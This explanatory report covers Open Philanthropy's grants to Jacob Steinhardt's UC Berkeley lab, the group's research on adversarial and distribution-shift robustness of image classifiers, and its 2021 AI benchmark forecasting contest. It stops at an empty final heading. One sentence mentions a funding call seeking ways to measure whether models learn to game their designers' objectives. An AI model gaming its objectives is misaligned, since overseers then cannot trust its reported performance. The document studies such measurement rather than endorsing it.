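# Open Philanthropy's grants to Jacob Steinhardt's UC Berkeley group for robustness, forecasting and alignment research

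## What was paid, when, and how to tell which work it supported

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, supported machine learning research by Jacob Steinhardt and his group at UC Berkeley from about 2019. The payments that name Steinhardt total roughly $5.4 million. About a fifth of that was a research grant for students, and most of the rest paid for computing.

The research mostly concerns robustness, alignment or AI forecasting. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data, whether by accident or because an adversary designed them to. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to future developments in AI, such as the best score any system will reach by a given date on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare systems).

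Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It made all the payments described here under its old name, but on 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said its mission was unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a press release that day, it said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The grants that name Steinhardt are a little over 0.1% of that total.

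Steinhardt is an associate professor. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from SCAI, a Singapore government conference on AI, lists him in two Berkeley departments, Statistics and Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS). He did his PhD at Stanford under Percy Liang and worked as a research scientist at OpenAI. Since October 2024 he has also run Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing AI systems.

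Most members of Steinhardt's Berkeley group are PhD students, several of whom he advises jointly with other professors. Open Philanthropy described the group as specialising in how to align machine learning systems. It also listed the lab among the research groups working on alignment, next to teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, in guidance for applicants to its PhD fellowship.

### The payments

The table lists every payment whose description names Steinhardt or his lab. A grant investigator is the member of Open Philanthropy's staff who looks into a proposed grant.

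| Award date | Amount | Recipient | Stated purpose | Grant investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | $2,351 | Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai | Technology costs of studying robustness, especially to unforeseen adversaries | Daniel Dewey |
| December 2019 | $1,111,000 over three years | UC Berkeley | Students working on robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and other areas of machine learning | Daniel Dewey |
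| March 2022 | $1,443,540 over three years | Hofvarpnir Studios | A computing cluster for Steinhardt's lab, also open to the Center for Human-Compatible AI | None named |
| November 2022 | $100,000 | Jacob Steinhardt | Operational support for the lab | None named |
| Unknown | $53,983 over two years | UC Berkeley | Development of a course on forecasting | None named |
| Unknown | $100,000 | Forecasting Research Institute | A forecasting benchmark for language models, with Steinhardt's lab | None named |
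| May 2025 | $2,587,634 over three years | UC Berkeley | Computing for the lab | None named |

The second row is the 2019 grant, the only large payment for people in the table. Open Philanthropy said the grant would let Steinhardt fund students. The list of subjects includes value learning, which means getting a system to learn what people value, and aggregating preferences, which means combining the wishes of many people into one decision. It ends with "other areas of machine learning", which could cover almost anything the group might do. Three years from the award date, given in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, is about the end of 2022.

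Funding for computing came later and was much larger. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* describes an award for Hofvarpnir to create a cluster of linked machines, on which researchers train and test models, and maintain it for three years. Two months after that term ended, a second, larger award went directly to the university. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* describes it as a follow-up to the March 2022 support. The lab shared the first award with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, another Berkeley research group, and "UC Berkeley affiliates" may use the computing bought with the second.

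The smallest payment was made under a contract rather than a grant, and Open Philanthropy noted that it does not usually publish such agreements. Both forecasting awards came through open calls. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for course development, and Steinhardt worked on the course with Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang. The benchmark funding came through Open Philanthropy's request for ways to test language model agents on consequential real-world tasks.

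Two other payments may belong with these, but their links to Steinhardt are inferred. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy contracted with Hypermind, a forecasting platform, for $147,180. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* describes the contract in one sentence, as support for forecasts on AI development. The platform, year and subject all fit the contest on AI benchmark scores that Steinhardt's group commissioned from Hypermind in 2021, so the inference is fairly safe. It is weaker for the $87,829 that Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley in August 2021 for postdoctoral research by Aditi Raghunathan. She worked on adversarial robustness, one of the group's subjects, but Open Philanthropy named no host for her, and Steinhardt was not the only Berkeley professor in that field.

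Open Philanthropy paid $121,124 under a second Hypermind contract of March 2021, which is easy to confuse with the first. It should stay out of any total because it funded a different tournament, held with the forecasting site Metaculus. That tournament covered hardware, research trends and economic effects as well as benchmarks.

### What the totals look like

A strict count takes only the seven payments in the table above. A loose count adds the first Hypermind contract and Raghunathan's postdoc.

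| Use | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and other technology costs | $4,033,525 | $4,033,525 |
| Research by students and postdocs | $1,111,000 | $1,198,829 |
| Forecasting projects and teaching | $153,983 | $301,163 |
| Running the lab | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,398,508** | **$5,633,517** |

The strict and loose counts give similar results. Computing accounts for 75% of the money under the strict count and 72% under the loose one, and research support accounts for about a fifth under both.

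Timing matters more, because the May 2025 award makes up 48% of the strict total and runs until about 2028, so it pays for work that is recent or still to come. The $2.65 million in awards dated 2019 to 2022 is a better starting point for comparing finished research with its cost. More of that sum was for the cluster than for the students.

Both counts also leave out money that went to students directly. Through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, Open Philanthropy supported individually chosen PhD students for up to five years. It picked ten for the 2020 class from more than 380 applicants, at a total cost of about $2.3 million. Two of the ten were Steinhardt's students: Dan Hendrycks, whom he advised with Dawn Song, and Frances Ding, whom he advised with Moritz Hardt. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists Meena Jagadeesan, whose advisers were Hardt, Michael Jordan and Steinhardt. It also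 lists Collin Burns, who was about to start at Berkeley, had no adviser listed, and later published with Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's profiles of its 2022 fellows include several Berkeley students but do not mention Steinhardt as anyone's adviser.

Open Philanthropy did not break these sums down by student. At the average for their classes, the four fellowships would total between $860,000 and $960,000, a little less than the 2019 grant. (The estimate is a range because the 2021 announcement refers to four fellows but profiles five.) Open Philanthropy therefore supported a good deal of the research by students associated with Steinhardt through fellowships rather than through his grant.

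### Tying a paper to a payment

It would be a mistake, then, to take every paper from the group between 2019 and 2022 and credit it to the grant. The main evidence is the acknowledgement, the note in which a paper's authors name their funders. The procedure has three steps:

1. Read the acknowledgement, and note which author each source of money supported.
2. Compare the paper's date, authors and subject with the terms of the payment.
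3. Look for other funders who might account for the same work.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* shows why the order of the steps matters. Steinhardt's student Hendrycks led the paper and wrote it with Steinhardt, Song and others. It introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of how well language models predict ordinary moral judgements. The second step alone would strongly suggest that the 2019 grant supported this work, because the paper came out in August 2020, eight months into the three-year grant, Steinhardt and his student wrote it, and a dataset of moral judgements closely fits "value learning".

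But *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) does not mention the $1,111,000 grant. It credits two fellowships for Hendrycks, one from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and one from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate grantmaker, paid for the dataset, and another NSF award supported the research. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for part of the paper through Hendrycks's fellowship, but the evidence does not show that the paper was an output of the $1,111,000 grant. Leaving out the other two funders would overstate Open Philanthropy's contribution.

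*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to tell from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Steinhardt is also an author, and the paper appeared in the last year of the 2019 grant, but the only funding listed in the acknowledgement is Burns's Open Philanthropy fellowship.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) credits "a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project" for Kang, Sun and Steinhardt, but does not specify which payment. The $2,351 contract is the better match. Those three are among the four people on it, its stated subject is the paper's subject, and the paper first appeared in August 2019, four months before the 2019 grant. However, "grant" is an odd word for the repayment of some technology costs, and a revised version of the paper cites conference papers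 from 2020, so the authors could have written the acknowledgement after the larger award. Neither payment would account for all of the paper's support, since it also credits the NSF and the Simons Foundation, and Kang and Sun did part of the work at OpenAI.

Papers that Hendrycks wrote with both of his advisers, Steinhardt and Song, are harder to match to a funding source. Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley a separate $330,000 over three years for Song's research on adversarial robustness. An acknowledgment of Open Philanthropy that doesn't specify the funding could therefore refer to her grant, Steinhardt's or the fellowship.

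An acknowledgement is much better evidence when it names a grant than when it omits one, because authors forget funders, and a student whose stipend came from the 2019 grant may have seen no reason to mention it. The computing money, which is three quarters of the strict total, is the hardest part to trace to particular results. Researchers can run experiments on a cluster without recording who paid for the machines, and a paper that does thank the cluster could have come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

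Open Philanthropy's own descriptions add little information. It described the 2019 grant in three sentences. It did not say what would count as success, name the students or explain the amount, and it added no later account of what came of the money. The entries for the two computing awards are just as short. Open Philanthropy stated a hoped-for result only for the smallest payment, $2,351, which it expected to "accelerate progress in adversarial, worst-case robustness". None of this makes the grants unusual or suspect, but Open Philanthropy stated too few expected results for an outsider to check the grants against them.

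### Steinhardt's other ties to the funder

Steinhardt has also worked for Open Philanthropy. The Hertz Foundation, which funded his graduate study, describes him in its biography *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* as a technical advisor to the Open Philanthropy Project, as the grantmaker was then called. Schmidt Sciences, which gave him a fellowship in 2023, lists Open Philanthropy among his former employers in its profile *Jacob Steinhardt*. Neither biography dates the work, so it is unclear whether it overlapped with the grants.

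He also helped to write one of the funder's calls for proposals. On 28 October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) credits the part on measuring and forecasting risks to Steinhardt and Nick Beckstead. They asked for ways to measure, among other things, whether models learn to game the objectives that their designers set. They also listed five criteria for judging proposals, while much less is public about the criteria for Steinhardt's own grants.

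The money from that part of the call went to other people. Open Philanthropy named David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan as the recipients under that heading. That account gives the call's total payout across all headings as $15,700,072, while Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives it as $14,459,002.

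Because of these ties, Open Philanthropy's decision to fund Steinhardt is, taken alone, weak evidence that the research was good. Open Philanthropy was backing someone it already knew and consulted, and in its grant descriptions it neither mentions the relationship nor explains how it handled any conflict of interest. The open calls behind the course and the benchmark provide a little more of a check, but those two awards together are under 3% of the strict total. The ties do not show that Steinhardt had any say over his own funding. Open Philanthropy named Daniel Dewey as the investigator for both the 2019 grant and the small contract, and funders in a young field often take advice from the same few researchers whose work they want to support.

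## What the robustness research tested and found

Much of the group's robustness research tests whether an image classifier trained to withstand one kind of altered image also withstands kinds not included in its training. This matters because someone who tampers with the classifier's inputs later can choose a kind the developer didn't train it on.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a model err. In images, the change is often too small for a person to see. An attacker with access to the model's internals can find one by starting with an image the model labels correctly and repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error.

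A size limit, written ε, keeps the altered picture close to the original. Under an L∞ limit, no colour value can change by more than ε, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two pictures, and an L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly after an adversary has altered them within the limit.

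The usual defence is adversarial training, which *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes as a loop. The developer generates the most damaging permitted version of each training picture, adjusts the model to reduce its error on those versions, and repeats the process against the adjusted model. This defence is limited because the developer has to decide beforehand which changes to permit. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal formalise the problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), where the unforeseen adversary can make every change the developer planned for, as well as others. The Berkeley experiments instead mostly tested attacks of an entirely different kind from those the developer planned for.

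### Unforeseen adversaries

Before the 2019 grant, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Tom Brown, Steinhardt and his student Dan Hendrycks released the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the work closest to the $2,351 contract. They built four new attacks. The JPEG attack alters a picture's compressed encoding and converts it back. The other three overlay fog, snow or a textured pattern called Gabor noise, and the attacker tunes each overlay to do the most damage. The team also adapted an "elastic" attack, which warps the picture, from earlier work and included three standard attacks that limit how much the pixels can change. This made eight kinds of attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of the ImageNet photograph collection.

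Comparing the attacks required a common scale, because the attack size, ε, means something different for each one. Its values ran from 0.0625 for the faintest snow to 612,000 for the largest L1 change. The team compared attacks by difficulty, measured as the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack could achieve at each size. They chose six sizes per attack so that these reference accuracies declined in a roughly similar way across attacks. Against L2 changes, for example, the reference accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest size and 19.9% at the largest. The match was loose at the largest sizes, where the reference accuracy was 1.1% for JPEG and 64.7% for fog, so the strongest fog was a much milder test than the strongest JPEG attack.

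The reference accuracies are the denominator of the paper's score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) ÷ (sum of the six reference accuracies)

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 70, 60, 40, 25, 10 and 5% as an attack grows stronger, for a total of 210. If the reference accuracies are 85, 80, 75, 65, 50 and 20%, they total 375. The model's UAR is 210 as a percentage of 375, or 56, which means it does a little over half as well as models trained against that attack. Dividing by the reference total helps distinguish a weak defence from a hard attack. However, a UAR of 100 does not guarantee safety, since the reference models fail on most pictures at the largest attack size.

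The table gives some of the results for models trained against elastic warping, alone or together with L∞ changes.

| Training attacks and sizes | UAR against L∞ | UAR against elastic |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic 4 | 36 | 81 |
| Elastic 8 | 31 | 91 |
| L∞ 4 and elastic 2 | 68 | 63 |
| L∞ 8 and elastic 4 | 35 | 65 |
| L∞ 16 and elastic 8 | 69 | 43 |

Stronger elastic training made the models better at withstanding warping but slightly worse at withstanding pixel changes. Models trained on both attacks all withstood warping less well than their counterparts trained on elastic attacks alone. Combining L∞ with L1 worked even less well, since models trained on L1 alone withstood both attacks better than the joint models at every size tested. The results changed little when the team reran part of the evaluation with different random seeds, and when it reran the attacks with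 50 optimisation steps instead of 200.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) had reported much the same three months earlier, including the finding that elastic training can hurt robustness to other attacks. It also suggested that training against L2 changes may work better than the more popular training against L∞ changes.

That suggestion held up in the October 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which kept the title but replaced most of the content. Max Kaufmann joined as a lead author, and Hendrycks had by then moved to the Center for AI Safety. The revised paper has eighteen new attacks, including wood-grain rings, coloured polygons and pixelation. It replaces UAR with a simpler score, UA2, a model's average accuracy against eight of the attacks at one medium strength. UA2 needs no reference models, but readers can no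 longer tell from a low score whether the defence was weak or the attacks were hard.

ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, classified 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly but had a UA2 of 1.6%. The strongest L∞ training raised UA2 to 10.0% and the strongest L2 training to 13.9%, though both cut accuracy on ordinary pictures to about 55%. Some newer models did better without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2, a large model, got nothing right under an L∞ attack but had a UA2 of 19.2%, and DINOv2 had the highest at 27.7%. L∞ robust accuracy, the field's most common measure, would on its own have been a poor guide to how these models ranked on UA2.

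### Changes that no adversary designed

Inputs also differ from training data by accident, such as when a camera changes or somebody uploads a cartoon. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested which of four remedies help with such changes: larger models, more training data, self-attention (layers that let distant parts of a picture influence each other) and data augmentation (training on distorted copies of the pictures). They also tested a claim from earlier work that success on artificial corruptions, such as computer-generated blur, does not carry over to real ones.

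Their main test set, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 images showing objects from 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions. Paid annotators filtered the images, and graduate students checked them again. The team also collected 1,000 blurry photographs and Google StreetView images of shopfronts, which let them vary the country, year or camera while holding the other two fixed.

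The paper's own remedy, DeepAugment, passes each training image through a compression or sharpening network that has been randomly altered, for instance by zeroing or negating some of its weights. The resulting image is strange but recognisable, and the classifier trains on it alongside the original. The next table shows error rates, so lower is better. AugMix is an earlier augmentation method that mixes simple edits. A dash means the paper gives no result.

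| Classifier | ImageNet-R | Blurry photographs | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 58.7% | 56.7% |
| With L∞ adversarial training | 68.6% | 71.6% | – |
| With ten times more labelled data | 62.8% | 54.8% | – |
| Larger model (ResNet-152) | 58.7% | 54.3% | – |
| With AugMix | 58.9% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 51.7% | – |

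The standard model misclassified only 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories, so most of the gap remains even for the best entry in the ImageNet-R column. Still, adding artificial distortions to the training images was enough to cut the error rate by more than ten points, which is good evidence against the claim that such methods cannot help with real changes. But no augmentation helped much with the shopfronts, where classifiers trained on North American shops made about twice as many errors in France.

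The paper's boldest claim, that DeepAugment and AugMix together beat a model trained on 1,000 times more labelled data, holds on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificial corruptions, a large network had a relative error of 44.5 with the two methods and 51.7 with the extra data. On ImageNet-R, its error rate was 47.9% with the two methods and 24.2% with the extra data. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the extra data came from Instagram, which has plenty of drawings and cartoons, so that model may have been trained on images similar to those in ImageNet-R. That is a fair caution about the comparison, but it doesn't prove the general claim.

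Nine of the thirteen authors were at Berkeley, including Hendrycks and both of his advisers, and three were at Google. The paper came out six months into the 2019 grant but lists no funder.

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) examined AdaBN, a remedy that needed less computation and was then getting impressive scores. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages and variances recorded during training. AdaBN recomputes those statistics on the new, unlabelled pictures and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.1% to 46.9%.

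A toy case from the paper shows how this can go wrong. A model sorts numbers into two equally common classes, centred on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. It draws the line at 0 and misclassifies about 2% of inputs. If seven-eighths of the new inputs belong to the lower class, the unchanged model still misclassifies about 2%. But the average input is now −1.5, and shifting every input up to restore an average of 0 moves the centre of the lower class to −0.5, close to the line, which raises the error rate to about 27%.

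Real networks failed in the same way. When the new pictures all came from a single category, accuracy with AdaBN fell below 50% on corrupted pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Leaving the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers unchanged largely fixed this. Adding a black border to each picture caused a different failure, because the dark edge lowered the averages for the whole image. On TinyImageNet, accuracy with the border was 22.6% without AdaBN and 11.8% with it. On ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs, AdaBN lowered accuracy by about two points. Burns and Steinhardt concluded that the method mainly helps when local texture changes, as it does in most of the corruption benchmarks. The study is narrow but useful, because it explains AdaBN's good benchmark scores and shows where not to trust them. Its subject and its date, March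 2021, fit the 2019 grant, though neither establishes who paid for it.

### Estimation from corrupted data

Steinhardt worked with Banghua Zhu (then a Berkeley PhD student) and the Berkeley professor Jiantao Jiao on how to analyse data that an adversary has tampered with. A few extreme values can ruin an ordinary average. If 990 sensors read 10 and an adversary sets ten others to a million, the average is about 10,000. The aim of robust statistics is to find estimates that stay close to the truth whatever the adversary writes into a small fraction ε of the data.

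The central idea is resilience, which Steinhardt had developed with Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant before the Berkeley grants. A dataset is resilient if removing any small part of it hardly moves its average. Suppose the clean data are resilient, and a statistician finds a large resilient subset of the corrupted data. That subset must share most of its points with the clean data. Because both sets are resilient, the average of the shared points is close to the average of each set. The subset's average is therefore close to the clean average, and the statistician never needs to identify the false entries.

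Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt extended this beyond averages in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019). One theorem bounds the error in estimating covariance, which describes how several quantities vary together. The bound depends on how common extreme values are in the clean data. Ignoring constants and sampling error, if a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, the bound grows like √ε when the clean data merely have bounded fourth moments, and like ε log(1/ε) when extremes are as rare as in a bell curve. With 1% of the data corrupted, those expressions come to about 10% and 5%. Unlike a benchmark score, a proven bound can't be overturned by a cleverer attack, but it holds only if the clean data meet the assumptions.

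The paper dates from September 2019, three months before the 2019 grant, so the grant cannot have paid for the original work. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) falls within the grant's term. It is about why practical algorithms can find such estimates, even though the underlying search problems could in principle trap them in bad answers.

### Whether image robustness bears on the funder's concerns

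Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI, but the relevance of mislabelled photographs to those risks is open to question. One objection is that people who want to fool a real system seldom need to keep their changes invisible. The 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* accepts this point, citing a 2018 paper by several researchers including Justin Gilmer, who also co-wrote *The Many Faces of Robustness*. A deeper objection is that a powerful system might pursue the wrong goal on ordinary inputs, which pixel-level robustness would not prevent.

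One reason to study images is that researchers can measure worst-case failure in them. The right answer is known, the permitted changes are exactly defined, and anyone can search for the worst change and check the result. Open Philanthropy described Raghunathan's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Advertisers also make such changes in practice, altering the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on older ads.

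This is a good argument for the measurements but a weaker one for the remedies, because the group's own results show that protection carries over poorly from one kind of altered photograph to another. Elastic training did not protect against pixel changes to the same photographs, and L∞ adversarial training increased errors on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment with AugMix worked well on blur and cartoons but raised UA2 only from 1.0% to 1.8%. There is therefore little reason to expect the protection to carry over to a language model or a robot. It is much easier to transfer the practice of testing a defence on attacks that its designers did not train against.

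The image problem was also still unsolved at the time of the 2023 revision, when the best model failed on 72% of attacked pictures. In 2025 *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* still presented imperceptible perturbations as a threat and adversarial training as the defence, but that passage only defines terms, so it doesn't show how much accuracy has risen since 2023. CIFAR-10 provides a longer record of results, and in 2021 Steinhardt's group asked forecasters to predict future ones.

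## How the forecasting contest was run and how the forecasts fared

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group opened its contest on Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts. It had six questions, which Alex Wei, Collin Burns, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Dan Hendrycks designed. Two of them were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. The other four asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark:

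- MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests
- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in short videos
- CIFAR-10 under attack, scored by robust accuracy

### The benchmarks and the rules

Hendrycks and others in the group had built MATH and MMLU. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the MATH problems come from contests for the best high school mathematicians in the US. A system has to produce each answer without a list of options. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU has questions on 57 subjects, taken from sources such as practice papers for American university entrance and graduate school exams. Guessing scores about 25%, and the builders estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

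When the benchmarks came out, the best systems scored about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The MATH paper reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and predicted that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. At least one person told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Forecasters had to predict the record score on each benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) reproduces the rules for MATH and MMLU. A score counted if a paper or an official channel of an industry lab had reported it by the forecast date, even if the lab had not released the model. Developers could train a model for MATH in any way that did not use the test questions, but a model specifically trained on MMLU data was ineligible for MMLU. Steinhardt would settle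 unclear cases on MATH himself.

Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates, with more money for the later ones. Forecasters had until the end of September to enter a probability distribution over possible scores. Hypermind paid them by a method close to a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they report their true probabilities.

Suppose such a rule sets the penalty for a yes-or-no forecast as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises it to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Exaggeration therefore costs money on average. A contest that divides a fixed pool can weaken the incentive to report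 honestly, because each person's payout may also depend on how well the others do.

### The first results

The table compares the forecasters' combined estimates for 30 June 2022 with the results. A 90% credible interval is the range that forecasters believed had a 90% chance of containing the true score.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
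| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

If the four questions had been independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have missed two or more of these intervals only about 5% of the time. But both misses concerned language models, so a single mistake about how fast those models were improving could account for both.

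Google published the record MATH score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question resolved. Steinhardt said he had been told this was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7%, the contest's most famous error, would have been slightly too high instead of far too low.

The delay would not have helped the forecasters for long, since they had predicted a MATH score of only 21% for June 2023. They were wrong about what was possible as well as when it would happen. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points to its score. Without that step, it would still have scored about 33%. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%.

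### The 2023 results and Steinhardt's ranking

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, spending an hour on them with his research group. Burns, Denain, Ruiqi Zhong, Cassidy Laidlaw and Erik Jones supplied most of the considerations. For MATH, they first extended the recent trend of 2.9 points a month, which would have given about 85% by June 2023. They then assumed progress would slow to 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. Adding up the likely gains from known techniques also gave 71%. Steinhardt raised his median to 73% after seeing that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had forecast 74%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

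A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra training scored 69.6% on MATH, and GPT-4 itself scored 86.4% on MMLU. Both results were well within Steinhardt's range. The Hypermind forecasters' median for MMLU had been only 72.5% in July, though they had updated their estimates by the time of the results. Steinhardt had said beforehand that 72.5% looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

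In August 2023 he ranked five sets of forecasts, from best to worst:

1. The Metaculus crowd, slightly ahead of Steinhardt
2. Steinhardt
3. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT)
4. Superforecasters in the XPT, meaning generalists with strong track records
5. Hypermind's forecasters

The ranking is useful but fairly weak evidence. It rests on two questions, and Steinhardt competed in the contest, wrote the ranking and judged unclear MATH scores. He had also moved his MATH forecast towards Metaculus, so the top two forecasts were not independent. He excluded a method that scored about ten points higher than the 69.6% result, from the same researchers, because it used training data that the rules did not allow. Counting it would have put the result at about 80%, still below Steinhardt's 80th percentile of 84%.

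The two XPT groups were harder to place because the tournament had asked them about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt therefore judged them against what Metaculus users in 2023 expected for 2024. Later evidence supports the order he chose. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, found that the experts had given the eventual outcomes on MATH and MMLU probabilities of 21.4% and 25%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3% and 7.2%. The experts' advantage was limited to some subjects, however. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

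### The missing results for 2024 and 2025

MATH is the only benchmark whose original forecasts can be followed through all four years. The record score can't go down, so the 2024 record must be at least as high as the 2023 score.

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | About 95% |

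The last result comes from a separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before the contest's final date. In 2021 Steinhardt found the 52% forecast surprisingly high, but AI systems came within two points of it three years early.

Steinhardt does not appear to have published a final review, which is a loss because the long-range forecasts were the most unusual part of the contest and carried the largest prizes. He posted reviews on the forum LessWrong, under the name jsteinhardt, in July 2022 and August 2023, but none there in the following two and a half years. The 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, so he published results for six of the sixteen benchmark forecasts. Metaculus had set up a copy of the MATH question for the later dates, *What will be state-of-the-art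 performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), but it was still unresolved in October 2025. The MMLU record in 2023 was 86.4%, so the later results were at least that high. There is no published comparison for video recognition or robust accuracy after the first year.

### Why the forecasters missed

Steinhardt considered several ways the contest, rather than the difficulty of the subject, could have led to poor forecasts. The pay was low. He estimated that 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each date. Hypermind's interface limited how widely a forecaster could spread probability on some questions, which could make the intervals too narrow. The forecasters may also have been more used to geopolitics than to AI.

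Another set of forecasts helps to test these explanations. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong track record and an interest in AI, to predict the highest score on the MATH benchmark in 2026. The team had better pay and more expertise than the contest's forecasters, and its software did not limit the spread of its forecast. Yet the score that Minerva reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026.

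Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster who entered the contest, gave an account of his own forecasts that is a closer test of the interface. On MATH, he had not used all the spread that Hypermind allowed. He said he would have given more weight to high scores with a better tool, but he was 90% sure that the actual result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He thought the limit mattered more for MMLU, and gave about a 40% chance that a better tool would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The interface is therefore a partial excuse for the MMLU forecasts but a poor one for the MATH forecasts. The two tests overlap somewhat, since Lifland was a member of Samotsvety.

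Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) attributes the misses more to his reasoning. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. He had also neglected how often models quickly mastered new language benchmarks. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, for instance, in about a year and a half. He placed 70th of 146 on the contest's leaderboard, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

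Spending on larger models explains little of the MATH result. The largest version of Minerva was almost nine times the size of the next one but scored only about 7 points higher. Voting among many answers added more than twice as many points, and the model also benefited from extra mathematical text and from writing out its reasoning step by step. Forecasters might still have underestimated how much companies would spend on larger models. The XPT gives some support to this, since both of its groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost under $200 million.

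It is harder to say whether AI researchers would have done better in 2021. Steinhardt thought most would have done worse than the forecasters, because he had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did and believed he was more optimistic than his colleagues. But he had not recorded a numerical prediction, and the rest of his evidence came from informal conversations. By 2023 he had partly changed his mind, after seeing experts do fairly well when they made formal predictions with some money at stake.

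### What anyone could do with the forecasts

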